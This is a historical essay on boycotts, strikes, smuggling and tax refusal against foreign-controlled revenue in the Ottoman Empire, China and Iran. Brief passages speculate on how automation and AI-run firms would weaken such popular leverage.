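Within two weeks, The Spectator (1908) reported that the boycott was affecting the empire's chief ports. One Austrian Lloyd steamer had to leave Salonika without unloading, and another could not take on 600 passengers at Constantinople. Pickets stood outside Austrian shops, and some Austrian firms feared bankruptcy. The magazine said nobody was using violence, but it also reported that a crowd in Jaffa had destroyed Austrian mail carts and letter boxes. A cable in the Auckland Star's *The Boycott of Austria* (1908) reported that thirty Austrian Lloyd steamers were unable to load or unload.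 These early reports show how fast the boycott spread, but they do not give Austria's total losses over the following months.

Boatmen and porters could hold up cargo at a port like Jaffa, where large ships anchored offshore and relied on small boats to bring it in. A shipping line could not leave a loaded ship waiting long, because every idle day cost it wages and coal. Austria-Hungary could not easily bring its own porters into an Ottoman port, because established groups of workers controlled the trade there and the authorities sympathized with them.

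Ottoman customers could refuse Austrian goods fairly easily because most had substitutes. Many Ottoman men wore fezzes made in Austria, for example, and some switched to felt caps. In Emerson's terms, the Ottoman public depended less on Austrian exporters than the exporters did on it. Iran's smokers had no substitute for tobacco and had to go without.

The Ottoman government could also restrain the boycott, which gave it something to offer Austria. A confused cable from early December in the Wairarapa Age's *The Balkan Crisis* (1908) links Austria's willingness to discuss compensation with government action over the customs porters, which had curbed the boycott at the main seaports. *The Ottoman Reaction to the Annexation of Bosnia-Herzegovina in 1908 by Austria-Hungary* (Yanikdağ, 1994) finds that the government used both the boycott and the support of other powers to drive a hard bargain.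 In 1909 Austria-Hungary paid 2.5 million Ottoman liras and made economic concessions, and the Ottomans recognized the annexation.

The payment was worth about 9 percent of the state revenue estimated for 1914, but Austria-Hungary kept the provinces. The boycott raised the price of recognition without threatening the occupation, because Austria-Hungary already had troops and officials in the provinces, and nobody in Salonika or Jaffa supplied them with anything they needed.

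As one of its economic concessions, Austria-Hungary agreed to an increase in Ottoman import duty, but Britain and Germany were still blocking the increase in 1914. Boycotting one country could not remove a restriction that several countries maintained together.

Sağun (2025), in *The 1910–1911 Boycott Against Greece According to Ottoman Archival Documents and Periodicals*, describes how Ottoman activists boycotted Greece after the Cretan assembly declared union with it, using the 1908 campaign as their model.

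### The Canton–Hong Kong strike and boycott, 1925–26

Hong Kong, a British colony, and Canton, the main city of southern China, depended on each other for trade. Motz traces this dependence to geography in *Great Britain, Hong Kong, and Canton* (1972). Hong Kong had a deep harbor, while only ships with a shallow draft could reach Canton. Canton had plenty of experienced port workers and a route to the markets of the interior. Chinese merchants called compradors connected the two cities. They worked under contract for Western firms, hiring and vouching for the firms' Chinese staff and trading on the firms' behalf.

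On 30 May 1925 police under British command shot dead at least nine demonstrators in Shanghai. Unions in Hong Kong and Canton called a strike in June, and it grew after troops under foreign command killed more than fifty protesters in Canton on 23 June. More than 50,000 people left Hong Kong in the first two weeks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strikes signal Hong Kong's dissatisfaction with British*. Chiculture, a website on Chinese culture, puts the eventual number at about 250,000, out of a population of some 800,000.

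Leaving Hong Kong made the strike easier for workers to sustain. In Canton, they were beyond the reach of the colony's police and could not be evicted for missing rent in Hong Kong. Canton's government, led by the Nationalist party (Kuomintang), helped to feed and house them. The Strike Committee also raised money from overseas Chinese, fines and the sale of seized goods. Its pickets blockaded the colony and stopped food and British goods at the border.

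Chiculture says that the value of Hong Kong's imports and exports in 1925 was half that of 1924. The strike began only in June, so trade must have almost stopped for the rest of the year if the figure is right, unless it was already poor. The figure is probably rough, but other evidence also points to severe losses. The cloth trade did only 40 percent of a normal year's business, although imports of raw cotton and yarn changed little. The British government lent the colony £3 million to keep its businesses going.

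Hong Kong gradually replaced much of the missing labor. Some strikers came back, newcomers replaced others, and by the later months of the strike the colony looked much as it had before. Its firms had more trouble replacing Canton as a market and as a route inland. Hong Kong's governor, Clementi (1926), told London that river steamers had carried an average of only 51 tons of cargo a day to Canton in September 1926. Trains still stopped at the border, and passengers walked across the bridge. Since early that month, only one company had sent British ocean-going ships to Canton, and it relied on the navy to protect them.

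The pickets enforced the boycott, sometimes brutally. Clementi passed on a report that pickets had robbed and beaten a company pensioner of about 75 and carried him off in a pig basket. He was not a neutral witness, and his information came largely from British businesses. Still, his despatches describe Chinese servants suddenly leaving their jobs in the foreign quarter because of intimidation, so some of the people who withheld their cooperation from the British did so out of fear of other Chinese.

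Canton limited the boycott's cost to itself by narrowing the target to Britain. The Strike Committee allowed ships from other countries to trade directly with Canton if they stayed away from Hong Kong. The boycott had hit Japanese firms in June 1925, but they benefited once it concentrated on Britain.

### How Canton ended the strike and raised a tax

On 18 September 1926 Canton's acting foreign minister, Eugene Chen, wrote to the British consul that the boycott would end by 10 October. He also announced a special tax of 2.5 percent on ordinary imports and 5 percent on luxuries, and a tax on exports. Importers would have to show a receipt before customs would clear their goods. Chen added that his government had agreed on these arrangements with the Strike Committee.

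Canton called the new charges taxes on consumption and production, but traders had to pay them to get goods through customs, so in practice they raised the tariff above the treaty limit. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, foreign powers had promised China surtaxes at the same rates, subject to terms that a later conference would settle. That conference broke up in 1926 without approving the surtaxes, so Canton was collecting them before the powers had authorized them.

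Clementi advised London to keep quiet about the tax until after 10 October. If the boycott had really ended by then, he wanted Britain to recognize the Canton government and discuss changes to its treaty rights and the customs tariff. Motz traces a wider shift in British policy toward the Kuomintang, from hostility to conciliation, and finds that the search for a solution to Hong Kong's crisis dominated Britain's China policy from 1926.

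Canton had its own reasons to stop. Its army was marching north to unify China, and the Strike Committee said it was lifting the blockade to support the campaign. Clementi thought the government wanted more revenue and an end to the pickets. In early October, a Hong Kong newspaper quoted Chen as saying that the strikers could be kept inactive but not dispersed, and the governor's despatch gave an estimate of two million dollars for moving them.

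The strikers had also demanded political rights and better working conditions in Hong Kong, and the September arrangement gave them neither. The pickets did not stop at once, either. In late October Clementi forwarded a broker's report that pickets in plain clothes were seizing goods on which traders had already paid the new tax. The Seamen's Union did better. According to the Public Record Office's *Strike and Boycott*, the British river-steamer companies gave in to the union in December and the Hong Kong government withdrew its support from the companies.

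The strikers imposed heavy losses on Hong Kong, but the Canton government benefited most. It gained a source of revenue two years before a national government began negotiating to regain China's control over its tariffs.

### What Remer found in the trade figures

Chinese activists organized many other boycotts, most of them against Japan. The American economist C. F. Remer tried to measure their effects in *A Study of Chinese Boycotts* (1933). He called a boycott effective if it reduced trade, and successful if it also changed the foreign government's behavior. He could measure effectiveness using China's import figures by region, month and type of goods.

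The Japanese economist Kuromatsu (黒松) set out Remer's results in detail in a 1934 review, *支那のボイコットに就て* ("On the boycotts in China"). The main boycotts of Japan compare as follows.

| Boycott | Effect on imports from Japan | What made the effect hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | Almost none | The falling price of silver, and famine |
| 1915 | Visible in some regions and months | The First World War |
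| 1919–21 | A fall in Central and South China, especially in cotton yarn | Changes in world trade after the war |
| 1923 | Hard to isolate | An earthquake that devastated Japanese industry |
| 1925 | A sharp fall in June, then a strong recovery | The change of target from Japan to Britain |
| 1927 | No clear effect | Civil war and general disorder |
| 1928–29 | Down 20–30 percent in Central and South China and about 10 percent in the North; up about 30 percent in Manchuria | Growth in Japan's total exports to China |
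| 1931–32 | The clearest fall, sharpest in Central and South China | New tariffs, civil war and weaker demand |

Remer estimated from this record that a year-long, nationwide boycott after a serious incident would cut imports from the target country by 10 percent in North China, 25 percent in Central China and 40 percent in the South. Boycotts worked best in commercial cities such as Shanghai, which had more modern industry of their own, and worst in Manchuria, where Japan ran the main railway and stationed troops.

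Trade statistics can easily make a boycott look more successful than it was. Japan's exports to China fell during the boycott of 1919–21, but its exports to Britain, the United States and other countries fell even more, so China was helping to make up for markets that Japan had lost elsewhere.

Boycotts could also shift the timing of purchases. Kuromatsu points out that imports of Japanese goods jumped just before and just after boycotts. This affects Remer's estimate for 1928–29, because he compared a year of boycott with the half-years on either side of it. Suppose a port normally imports 100 crates a month, but 80 during a boycott and 110 just before and after it. Comparing the boycott months with those around them shows a fall of 27 percent, although imports were only 20 percent below normal. Even the 20 percent overstates the lost trade, because merchants bought some of the missing goods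 early or late.

### Substitutes and costs

In 1931–32 British cotton cloth gained market share in China as Japanese cloth lost it. Chinese factories also gained from several boycotts. The boycotts hurt Japanese consumer goods more than machinery, which Chinese buyers had more trouble replacing. Not all consumer goods suffered, though, and imports of Japanese bicycles rose sixfold between 1931 and 1932.

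Substitutes made boycotts easier to sustain, but they also reduced the trade that a later boycott could threaten. Cotton yarn was once a major Japanese export to China, but by the early 1930s China's own mills had grown so much that yarn was no longer very important in trade between the two countries. Japanese exporters responded to the boycotts by seeking replacement customers outside China, and by the time of Remer's study they were selling far more in Southeast Asia.

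The boycotts caused shortages that raised prices for Chinese consumers and let Chinese manufacturers who competed with Japanese firms charge more. Remer compared boycotts with strikes, which can be powerful but are expensive for the people who use them, and he thought that China had done itself great harm. Kuromatsu argued that the boycotts' main economic effect was domestic, because boycott organizations had begun to charge levies on boycotted goods and put some of the money into Chinese industry. *Consumption as Resistance* (2016) faults Remer for concentrating on trade statistics and giving too little attention to the organizations and symbols behind the boycotts.

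Even the most effective Chinese boycott did not change Japanese policy in Manchuria, which Japan invaded in 1931. *Chinese Boycotts versus Japanese Bombs*, from University of Michigan Press, concludes that the 1931–32 campaign neither broke Japan's economic dominance nor stopped its aggression. Japanese exporters needed Chinese customers, but the army in Manchuria wanted land and resources that it could take by force. *A synopsis of the boycott in China*, a 1932 pamphlet, accused the Chinese government of directing the campaign and called it "tantamount to an act of war". Japanese forces had attacked Shanghai that January after demanding that the city suppress its anti-Japanese organizations, so a boycott that hurt the other side's merchants could also give its army a pretext to attack.

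### Workers, buyers and frightened governments

Iran's tobacco company depended mainly on local buyers, but their boycott worked so quickly because the shah feared his own people. If he had felt safe, the company could have waited, since few smokers would have abstained for the fifty years of its concession. Growers and merchants helped by withholding tobacco, but no strike by tobacco workers determined the outcome.

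In the Ottoman ports, workers put more pressure on Austrian trade than shopkeepers did. A few thousand porters and boatmen could stop a ship on the day it arrived, long before shopkeepers ran down their stocks of Austrian sugar or cloth. The Ottoman government had good reason to fear the crowds, because a revolution had restored the constitution only that July. But the crowds were angry with Vienna, so the Ottoman government could use their anger in the negotiations. The boycott brought the Austrian government complaints from firms that were losing money, but no revolt at home.

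Workers in Hong Kong began with great leverage but lost much of it as others took their jobs. The loss of trade with Canton hurt the colony for longer because a neighboring government sheltered the strikers and tolerated the pickets. That government needed the strikers' support against its rivals but found them hard to control. Once it cared more about a tax and an army than about the strike, the strikers had little say in the terms on which the strike ended.

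Machines would weaken each of these kinds of leverage in a different way. Automated cranes could have unloaded the Austrian steamers at Salonika, but people could still have refused to buy the cargo. An AI-run company that sold only to other AI-run companies would not need those customers. A shah with machines for guards could have enforced the monopoly for much longer, because the guards would have had no family in the bazaar and no cleric to obey.

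## Tax refusal and smuggling

Creditors who collect a tax themselves lose money whenever somebody avoids paying it. The Ottoman debt council's tobacco revenue depended on people who counted the plants in each field, weighed the leaf, watched the road to the warehouse and checked the packets in the shops. Nearly all of them were local, and any of them could choose to ignore untaxed tobacco.

Refusing an ordinary tax hurts the local government first. If Ottoman taxpayers in 1914 had withheld a fifth of the taxes that went to the government rather than the debt council, soldiers and officials would have gone unpaid while the bondholders collected as usual. The bondholders would have lost money only if the government had collapsed or become desperate enough to seize the taxes pledged to them.

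Smuggling differs from a boycott because the people who take part gain financially. Iranians who joined the 1891 boycott had to give up tobacco, whereas Ottoman smokers who bought from smugglers got cheaper cigarettes. Smuggling therefore needs no oath, strike fund or religious ruling to keep it going. But it has no leader who can offer to call it off in return for a concession.

### How growers and smugglers evaded the Régie

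The Ottoman tobacco monopoly, the Régie, faced smuggling from its foundation in 1883 until its abolition in 1925. Before it took over, private factories could make cigarettes if they put a state stamp on each packet. Birdal reports in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* that the number of factories fell within a year from between 300 and 450 to 12, all of them the Régie's. Growers now needed a license and a plot of at least half a *dönüm* (about 460 square meters), a rule meant to stop people from growing a little for themselves and their neighbors. Growers could not plant behind stone walls, where inspectors might miss the crop. Guards registered the tobacco before and after the harvest and escorted it to the Régie's warehouses. Growers could legally sell it only to the Régie or to exporters.

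Growers complained that the Régie underweighed their leaf and marked down its quality. If the harvest came to less than the registered amount, they had to pay for the difference. The number of growers fell from about 227,000 in 1882–83 to 101,000 five years later. Smugglers offered growers two or three times the Régie's price and still sold the tobacco for less than the Régie did, often with cigarette papers that carried forged Régie trademarks.

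Villagers protected the smuggling trade. Guards had to bring the village headman or the imam to search a house, and both men often hid, which gave the household time to move its tobacco. If the guards found nothing, the household could sue. Badly paid soldiers joined the smugglers, and in Samsun in 1893 the courts dropped more than 100 smuggling complaints without examining them. Oruç's *İşkodra’da Reji Şirketi ve Tütün Kaçakçılığı, 1885-1910* reports that large and small growers and traders in Shkodër, in Ottoman Albania, all opposed the Régie company, and that smuggling surged there too.

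Crowds also attacked Régie property in Tokat, Zile and Harput. A cleric in Giresun preached against smoking, as clerics did in Iran, but his listeners went on smoking. Birdal finds that religion mattered little in these protests, which were mainly about prices, and that most of the rioters in Samsun were Greek tobacco growers.

### How much tobacco escaped

In 1890 the Régie legally sold 6 million kilograms of tobacco, while estimates put illegal sales at 12 to 13 million. If those estimates are right, about two-thirds of the tobacco that Ottoman smokers bought was contraband. According to a French report of 1897, evasion was lower, with the Régie registering 70 to 80 percent of the crop in the main tobacco districts and about half elsewhere.

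The figures are for different years. The French report covers the whole crop, including the large part that was exported, while the estimate for 1890 covers sales inside the empire. Growers could also register tobacco and then sell some of it illegally. Both figures are rough because nobody could weigh the contraband.

The company's seizures peaked at about 314,000 kilograms in 1897–98, which would be about 2.5 percent of the contraband trade if that trade was still as large as in 1890.

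### The guards and the dead

The Régie's concession required the company to appoint its own anti-smuggling officers and promised them full government help (Altunsoy, 2021, *Reji Uygulamaları ve Tütün Kaçakçılığını Engellemeye Yönelik Bir Girişim*). The company built a private armed force, the *kolcus*, and later added "cordon" units to support them. By Birdal's figures, the surveillance staff grew from about 3,600 in 1887–88 to 6,500 in 1896–97. In 1898–99 the company spent 208,000 liras on surveillance and made a net profit of 90,000.

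Nobody has reliably established how many people died in the fighting. Birdal gives a figure of more than 20,000, taken from a 1967 work, but in a note he cites a 1928 work that puts the number at 50,000 to 60,000 between 1884 and 1908. *Ottoman Tobacco Company*, an encyclopedia-style page, attributes the figure of 20,000 to "official records and testimonies" and applies it to the whole period from 1883 to 1925. The page also seems to count everyone who died in the clashes, including guards.

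The lower figure is fewer than 500 deaths a year over 42 years, and the higher one is more than 2,000 a year over 24. They cannot both be right, and the higher one appeared soon after the Régie ended, when people still hated it. The Ottoman government blamed the company's rules and low prices for thousands of deaths, so the toll was probably in the thousands at least.

### Why the Régie survived

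The Régie owed the debt council 750,000 liras a year even if it made a loss, so smuggling hurt its shareholders before it hurt the bondholders. After paying this sum, the Régie lost about 365,000 liras over its first three years. Smuggling was one cause, but setting up the company had also cost more than expected, and Egypt had opened its market to Greek tobacco, which cut the export duties the Régie collected.

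The council bore part of the losses. It received only 650,000 liras in 1885–86 because it had to advance money to the company. From 1884 to 1914 it received an average of 762,000 liras a year from the Régie, barely more than the 750,000 it had collected itself in 1882–83, while its other revenues grew much faster. Smugglers probably cost the bondholders much of this missing growth, but they did not stop the payments.

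Sultan Abdülhamid had little wish to help the Régie against smugglers. The concession gave his government a share of the profits, rising from 30 to 75 percent as profits grew, partly to encourage it to act against smuggling. But the government received little even in the years when there were profits to share, and policing tobacco was very unpopular. Abdülhamid could not easily get rid of the company either, because the debt council threatened that he would lose access to foreign loans. *Tobacco smuggling in the Black-Sea region of the Ottoman Empire 1883-1914* adds that the government put up with the Régie because the company could provide quick advances in a crisis.

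Smuggling declined in the 1900s mainly because growers found better-paying legal buyers. World demand for Turkish tobacco was rising, and in 1902–03 exporters paid about 50 percent more than the Régie. Tobacco that might have gone to smugglers now went abroad, and the Régie's domestic sales rose. After the revolution of 1908, the new government also took a harder line against smugglers. The Régie's net profit reached 696,000 liras in 1910–11.

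The government ran short of money during the Balkan War in 1912, so it borrowed from the company and agreed to extend its concession. The Turkish parliament abolished the Régie in February 1925, after a war and a change of regime. It kept the monopoly and most of the company's organization for the state rather than allowing private factories again.

### The Anatolian tax revolts of 1906–07

In the 1900s the Ottoman government tried to raise more money through a personal tax and a tax on domestic animals. It introduced the animal tax in 1903, during an economic downturn, according to *The Tax on Animals in the Ottoman Empire (1903-1907) and Public Reactions* (2024). Drought made both taxes harder to pay. Neither was among the revenues that the decree of 1881 had assigned to the debt council.

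The best-known revolt began in Erzurum, in eastern Anatolia. Protests broke out there in March 1906 and again in October, when a crowd fought the police and seized the governor. Batman's *Tax Revolts in the Late Ottoman Empire*, which covers Erzurum in the chapter "Nothing to give other than shirts", treats such protests as bargaining between townspeople and officials over how far the central government's power reached.

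In Kastamonu, in the north, the trade guilds asked the government to drop the personal tax. *II. Meşrutiyet Öncesi Kastamonu’da Bir Ayaklanma Girişimi* (2011) reports that the government refused and an attempted uprising followed. Complaints about local officials and agitation by the Young Turks, who opposed the sultan, also contributed. The government abolished both taxes on 25 March 1907.

The townspeople won what they asked for, but probably not because of the money they withheld. The government turned down a peaceful request in Kastamonu but gave way after violence in several towns, which suggests that it feared losing control of the provinces more than it missed the revenue. It arrested many of the Erzurum leaders late in 1907, and they went free only after the revolution the following year. The bondholders collected their own taxes throughout.

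### Iran's merchants and Joseph Naus

Iranian merchants had more direct reasons to resist the customs service under its Belgian director, Joseph Naus. Some had profited from leasing customs houses until his reforms abolished the practice. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the export duty on opium rose from about 2.5 to 20 percent and the duty on barley from under 2 to between 30 and 40 percent. Clearing goods also became slower and more expensive. Protests began in Shiraz, Tehran and Isfahan in the summer of 1900 and had spread to almost every major town by winter.

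Merchants could not refuse to pay, because customs officers could hold their goods until they did. The reforms had also made smuggling much harder. The Tehran dealers who shut their shops in April 1905 were therefore striking rather than refusing tax. They could disrupt the capital's trade, but officers collected the duties at distant ports and border posts, so the shah could hold out.

Naus lost his post only after a much larger protest in 1906 forced the shah to accept an elected parliament, which called for the dismissal of the heads of the customs. The merchants had got rid of a hated official, but another Belgian, Joseph Mornard, replaced him, and customs revenue still secured foreign loans.

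### The Sichuan railway protection movement, 1911

The provincial railway company in Sichuan, in western China, had raised much of its money through a compulsory levy on landowners, who received shares in return. In May 1911 the imperial government announced that it would nationalize China's main railway lines. Days later it signed a £6 million loan for railways in central China with British, French, German and American banks. It offered Sichuan's shareholders poor compensation and refused to cover the money the company's managers had lost in speculation. Many people in the province concluded that the government was taking their railway and handing it to foreigners.

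Shops and schools in Chengdu, the provincial capital, closed in late August. In early September the shareholders' meeting resolved to stop paying the land tax and its surcharges. On 7 September the governor-general arrested the movement's leaders, and his troops fired on a crowd asking for their release, killing dozens. Armed bands then surrounded the city.

The tax refusal had lasted only days before the shooting, far too little time to empty the treasury. It mattered more as open defiance, which provoked the governor-general into a crackdown and turned a dispute over compensation into an armed rising. The government sent in troops from neighboring Hubei. Other soldiers in Hubei mutinied at Wuchang on 10 October and began the revolution that overthrew the dynasty. The absence of the troops sent to Sichuan may have helped the mutineers, although the mutineers had already been planning a revolt.

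The tax refusal could not have hurt the foreign banks much, since they had secured the loan on revenues in Hubei and Hunan. The new republic accepted the loan. After the dynasty fell, foreigners controlled more of China's revenue than before. During the revolution the foreign-run customs service had taken custody of the duties it previously only assessed, and in 1913 China pledged its salt revenue for an even larger foreign loan.

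### Why none of these refusals ended foreign control

Only the tobacco smugglers took money directly from a foreign-owned company year after year. They profited from the gap between the Régie's buying and selling prices, so they depended on the monopoly they were undermining. Smugglers and growers may have earned more this way than they would have from a formal tax strike, but they faced armed guards for decades.

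The Anatolian townspeople won more quickly because they threatened public order and wanted something the sultan could grant without asking his creditors. If he had abolished the debt council, he would have lost his credit and perhaps faced foreign warships. The Iranian and Chinese protesters helped bring down a minister and a dynasty, but the governments that followed inherited the same debts and needed new loans. In each case, ending foreign control required a government willing to break with its creditors and able to survive their response.

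### If machines supplied the revenue

Tax refusal gives people power only if the government needs their money. Suppose taxes on wages and household spending supply 60 percent of a government's revenue. If people withhold half of that money, the government loses 30 percent of its revenue and may not be able to pay its police. If AI-run companies supply nearly all the revenue and households only 5 percent, the same refusal reduces it by 2.5 percent. The government could make up the loss by cutting payments to the people refusing, who might by then depend on public money to live. Governments funded mainly by oil are already partly in this position.

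Automated collection would also remove many of the people who protected Ottoman smugglers. A system that deducted tax from every electronic payment would need no headman to accompany searches and no underpaid soldiers who might side with the smugglers. People could still trade undetected in cash or by barter, which might help them get by but would give them little influence over a ruler who did not need the tax.

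The power to refuse taxes would pass to whoever owned the machines. The owners of a few large data centers could threaten a government's budget as millions of salt buyers once could, and could act together much more easily.

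## Nationalist mobilization and repudiation by governments

In 1923 Sun Yat-sen, who led China's Nationalist party and ran a government in Canton, claimed Canton's share of the customs surplus and threatened to seize it. The foreign powers sent gunboats and he backed down. Three years later the same party put its own surtax on foreign trade, and Britain decided to tolerate it. By 1930 a Nationalist government had won back the right to set all of China's duties.

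Fung (1987), in *The Chinese Nationalists and the Unequal Treaties 1924–1931*, traces the campaign against the treaties to an earlier movement, under the last dynasty, to recover rights lost to foreigners. That movement was peaceful and mostly about economic interests, while the campaign after the First World War was much more political and sometimes violent. The later campaign also drew strength from Germany and Austria having given up their treaty privileges. Fung calls the cause a bond between the governments in Beijing and Canton, which were otherwise enemies, so the foreign powers could not expect any Chinese government to defend the treaties.

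### A tax Britain would not fight over

The surtaxes that the powers promised China at the Washington Conference were slow to arrive. The powers signed the treaty in February 1922, but it came into force only in August 1925, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between the United States of America, Belgium, the British Empire, China* (1922). Canton stopped waiting in 1926 and announced similar taxes as it ended the strike against Hong Kong. Brunero reports that Canton set up its own inspection corps to collect them, and disbanded the corps once the powers agreed to the taxes on condition that the Customs handled them.

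British officials accepted the taxes because they saw no other way to end the boycott and thought them a small concession. They had considered force, but Britain's defense planners concluded that the empire could not mount a large offensive in China alone and that even an international one would probably not be worthwhile. In September 1926 the United States declined to help seize the strike committee's boats. The boycott had singled out Britain, and the other powers saw little reason to get involved.

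Meanwhile the Nationalist army was marching north. In December 1926 Britain sent the other powers a memorandum proposing a more conciliatory policy, including granting the surtaxes immediately.

### Hankou and Shanghai in 1927

The British concession at Hankou was a small district on the Yangzi with a British-run council. The Nationalists had taken the surrounding city in 1926. British marines withdrew rather than fire on a Chinese crowd, which overran the concession on 4 January 1927. Organizers called Chinese employees out of British firms for a mass meeting and threatened to compel anyone who stayed away to attend. According to UK Parliament records, the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons that the Nationalist foreign minister, Eugene Chen, had apologized at once for damage to the war memorial. In February, Britain agreed to give up the concession.

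Britain could have retaken Hankou, but it would then have had to run a few streets of offices and warehouses that depended on a hostile city for workers and customers. It valued Shanghai more and sent over 10,000 troops there. When the Nationalists captured the Chinese parts of Shanghai in March, they left the foreign-run International Settlement alone. That same month, Nationalist soldiers looted foreign property in Nanjing and killed several foreigners, and foreign gunboats shelled the city. The foreign powers were still willing to use force, but they had become more selective about what they would defend, and a crowd backed by an army could take places they considered not worth fighting for.

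### The man whose signature released the money

Francis Aglen had headed the Customs since 1911. He controlled the account from which China paid its foreign debts, and the government in Beijing, then dominated by the warlord Zhang Zuolin, kept pressing him to approve loans from it. "The Chinese Government cannot get my signature against my will," Aglen wrote, but added that it could always dismiss him and get somebody else's.

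Beijing dismissed Aglen on 1 February 1927. It had wanted him to order the collection of surtaxes at every port. He was reluctant to order a tax that the powers had not all approved, and an order from Beijing might have split the Customs, since the Nationalists held many of the ports. He went south to talk to them, which gave Beijing its pretext. The British minister in China, Miles Lampson, protested and brought in the other foreign diplomats, but they secured only an arrangement for Aglen to keep his title for another year. Aglen had expected Shanghai's Chinese bankers to demand his return, but they never did.

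Aglen's signature, which looked like a chokepoint in the terms of the bargaining theory, gave him leverage only while he held his post, and his employer could give the post to another man. A weak northern regime with no mass movement behind it, rather than the Nationalists, removed him. The Nationalist movement helped indirectly. Beijing had to compete with a rival that was already collecting surtaxes, and the gunboats that had protected the Customs in 1923 did not come.

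When the Nationalists took Beijing in June 1928, Aglen's succession was still unsettled. Lampson backed Arthur Edwardes, whom Aglen had chosen. The Nationalists preferred Frederick Maze, the commissioner at Shanghai, who had learned to work with them. They recognized Edwardes as acting head in October 1928, but only on the terms that the finance ministry would appoint commissioners and that he could not punish Maze. Edwardes soon tried to send Maze on permanent leave, failed, and resigned on 31 December.

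### Tariff treaties, one power at a time

The Nationalist government's declaration of 7 July 1928, printed in *Text of Recent Sino-Foreign Treaties, Etc*, called for new treaties based on equality and respect for territorial sovereignty. China would treat expired treaties as no longer binding and apply interim rules until new ones replaced them. It would seek to end treaties still in force by proper procedure rather than denounce them immediately.

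This affected the smaller powers first. The Directory and Chronicle (1938) lists Belgium's treaty as expiring in October 1926, Spain's in May 1927, Portugal's in April 1928, and Italy's and Denmark's in June 1928. The Beijing government had already declared the Belgian treaty over in 1926. Belgium, which had no fleet to send, took the matter to the international court at The Hague, then decided to negotiate.

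The United States broke with the other large powers in its treaty with China of 25 July 1928, reprinted in the US State Department's *Treaty Series No. 773* (1928). The treaty annulled every earlier provision on Chinese duties and recognized "complete national tariff autonomy". In return, each country had to treat the other's trade no worse than anyone else's. If Japan or Britain had kept the old 5 percent rate, Americans could have claimed it too. China therefore needed all the powers to agree before the American concession was worth much, though each power that signed left the rest more isolated.

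Britain signed its treaty with China on 20 December 1928. The treaty came into force on 1 February 1929, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between His Majesty and the President of the Chinese Republic* (1928), and China's new tariff started the same day. The American treaty took effect later, because its terms set the date at four months after the United States and China exchanged ratifications, which they did on 20 February.

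The new import duties ran from about 7 to 27 percent. China had chosen rates close to those the powers had discussed at the failed tariff conference of 1925–26, which made it hard for the powers to refuse them. Japan had the most to lose from higher duties because, of the main trading powers, it sold China the most goods that competed with Chinese factories. It let the new tariff apply to its goods but did not fully recognize China's freedom to set duties until May 1930, and only after China had promised not to raise the rates on a list of Japanese goods for three years.

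### What China gained

Brunero gives the customs revenue for each year, in millions of Chinese dollars:

| Year | Import duty | Total customs revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 54.4 | 107.2 |
| 1928 | 72.5 | 128.3 |
| 1929 | 167.1 | 238.1 |
| 1930 | 211.6 | 281.4 |
| 1931 | 314.7 | 385.0 |

Total revenue rose by 86 percent between 1928 and 1929, and import duty more than doubled. Part of the increase came from surtaxes that Chinese authorities had already been collecting outside the Customs' own accounts, and part from the recovery of trade with Japan after a boycott ended in May 1929. Still, the higher duty rates must explain most of the increase that year. Later figures are harder to interpret because silver was losing value and in 1930 China began to charge import duties in a unit tied to gold.

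Payments on foreign loans and indemnities secured on customs revenue took the equivalent of about $80 million in 1928 and $91 million in 1929. That left roughly $48 million and $147 million, respectively, for running costs, domestic debts and the government. China had tripled its own part of the revenue without reducing payments to the foreign bondholders, whose security had improved. Importers and their Chinese customers bore the cost.

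This may be the main reason the powers gave way. The higher tariff hurt foreign merchants but benefited foreign creditors. If the Nationalists had also tried to cancel the debts, merchants and creditors would have united against them.

### Chinese staff, foreign officers

The Customs could not work without the Chinese clerks, boatmen and examiners who made up most of its staff. At Canton in 1926, strike pickets seized these employees in twos and threes and, according to the commissioner there, Hayley Bell, usually tortured them. Other employees formed a union, and Bell dismissed two of its leaders. When pickets seized five boats on their way to the customs house, Bell and some of his staff sat on them for ten hours until the pickets released the boats. He also threatened to close the port, which gave him some leverage because Canton needed the trade. His letters tend to be dramatic, but they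 leave little doubt that the service at Canton depended on what the Canton government would tolerate.

Foreign troops could guard some of the customs houses, such as the one in Shanghai's International Settlement. Shanghai brought in 45 percent of customs revenue in 1929. But the goods still had to travel on to buyers in Chinese-held territory, where a Chinese government could tax them again with its own inspectors, as Canton had shown. If the surrounding government refused to recognize a customs house, merchants would have had to pay both taxes, and they would have objected.

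The Nationalists could therefore have broken the Customs, but they chose to keep it. When Maze took office in 1929, he swore loyalty to the Nationalist party as well as the government. Shanghai's foreign community shunned him because of his bitter contest with Edwardes for the post. He opened a head office in Nanjing, the new capital, although most of the work stayed in Shanghai. He supported promoting Chinese staff to responsible posts and also lifted a ban on hiring foreigners that Edwardes had imposed in 1927. Even Lampson, who had called him dishonest, admitted within a year that the service was in a better state than anyone had dared to hope.

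China had regained control of its tariff but still needed lenders. The government kept the foreigners partly because investors trusted a revenue that foreigners helped to manage, which was also why the sultan had kept the Ottoman debt council. Between 1928 and 1933 the government authorized more than two billion dollars of domestic loans secured on the customs, which supplied about two-fifths to just over half of its income. In the early 1930s military spending and debt payments together took 70 to 80 percent of the budget.

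The Nationalists treated the Salt Inspectorate more roughly. They closed its offices as their army advanced in 1927, but the finance minister, T. V. Soong, revived it the next year under his own ministry. Foreign officers returned to work beside Chinese ones, and the ministry took over responsibility for paying the lenders from the inspectors. The central government's salt income rose from $29.5 million in the year to June 1929 to $122.2 million the next year. Much of that increase probably came from persuading provincial commanders to pass money on, since Chinese armies had been diverting far more salt revenue than foreigners had.

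### Iran refuses a loan, and loses a treasurer

Iran's nationalists started earlier and with fewer resources. The country's first parliament met in October 1906, and within weeks it rejected a joint loan from Britain and Russia. The deputies wanted to raise the money from Iranians through a national bank. Merchants promised capital and some women offered their jewelry, but the subscriptions fell far short and the bank never opened. Parliament could block a foreign loan by vote but could not raise the money to replace it that way, and in 1911 the government borrowed £1.25 million from the British-owned Imperial Bank.

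By then the two powers had settled their quarrel by dividing Iran, in 1907, into a Russian sphere in the north, a British one in the southeast and a neutral zone between them, without asking Iran. Parliament looked for help from a country with no stake in the matter and hired an American, Morgan Shuster, as treasurer-general. He arrived in May 1911, and a law in June gave him control over all revenue and spending. He began to build a treasury police force to collect taxes from landowners who had never paid much. Joseph Mornard, the Belgian head of the customs, at first resisted giving up control of his accounts.

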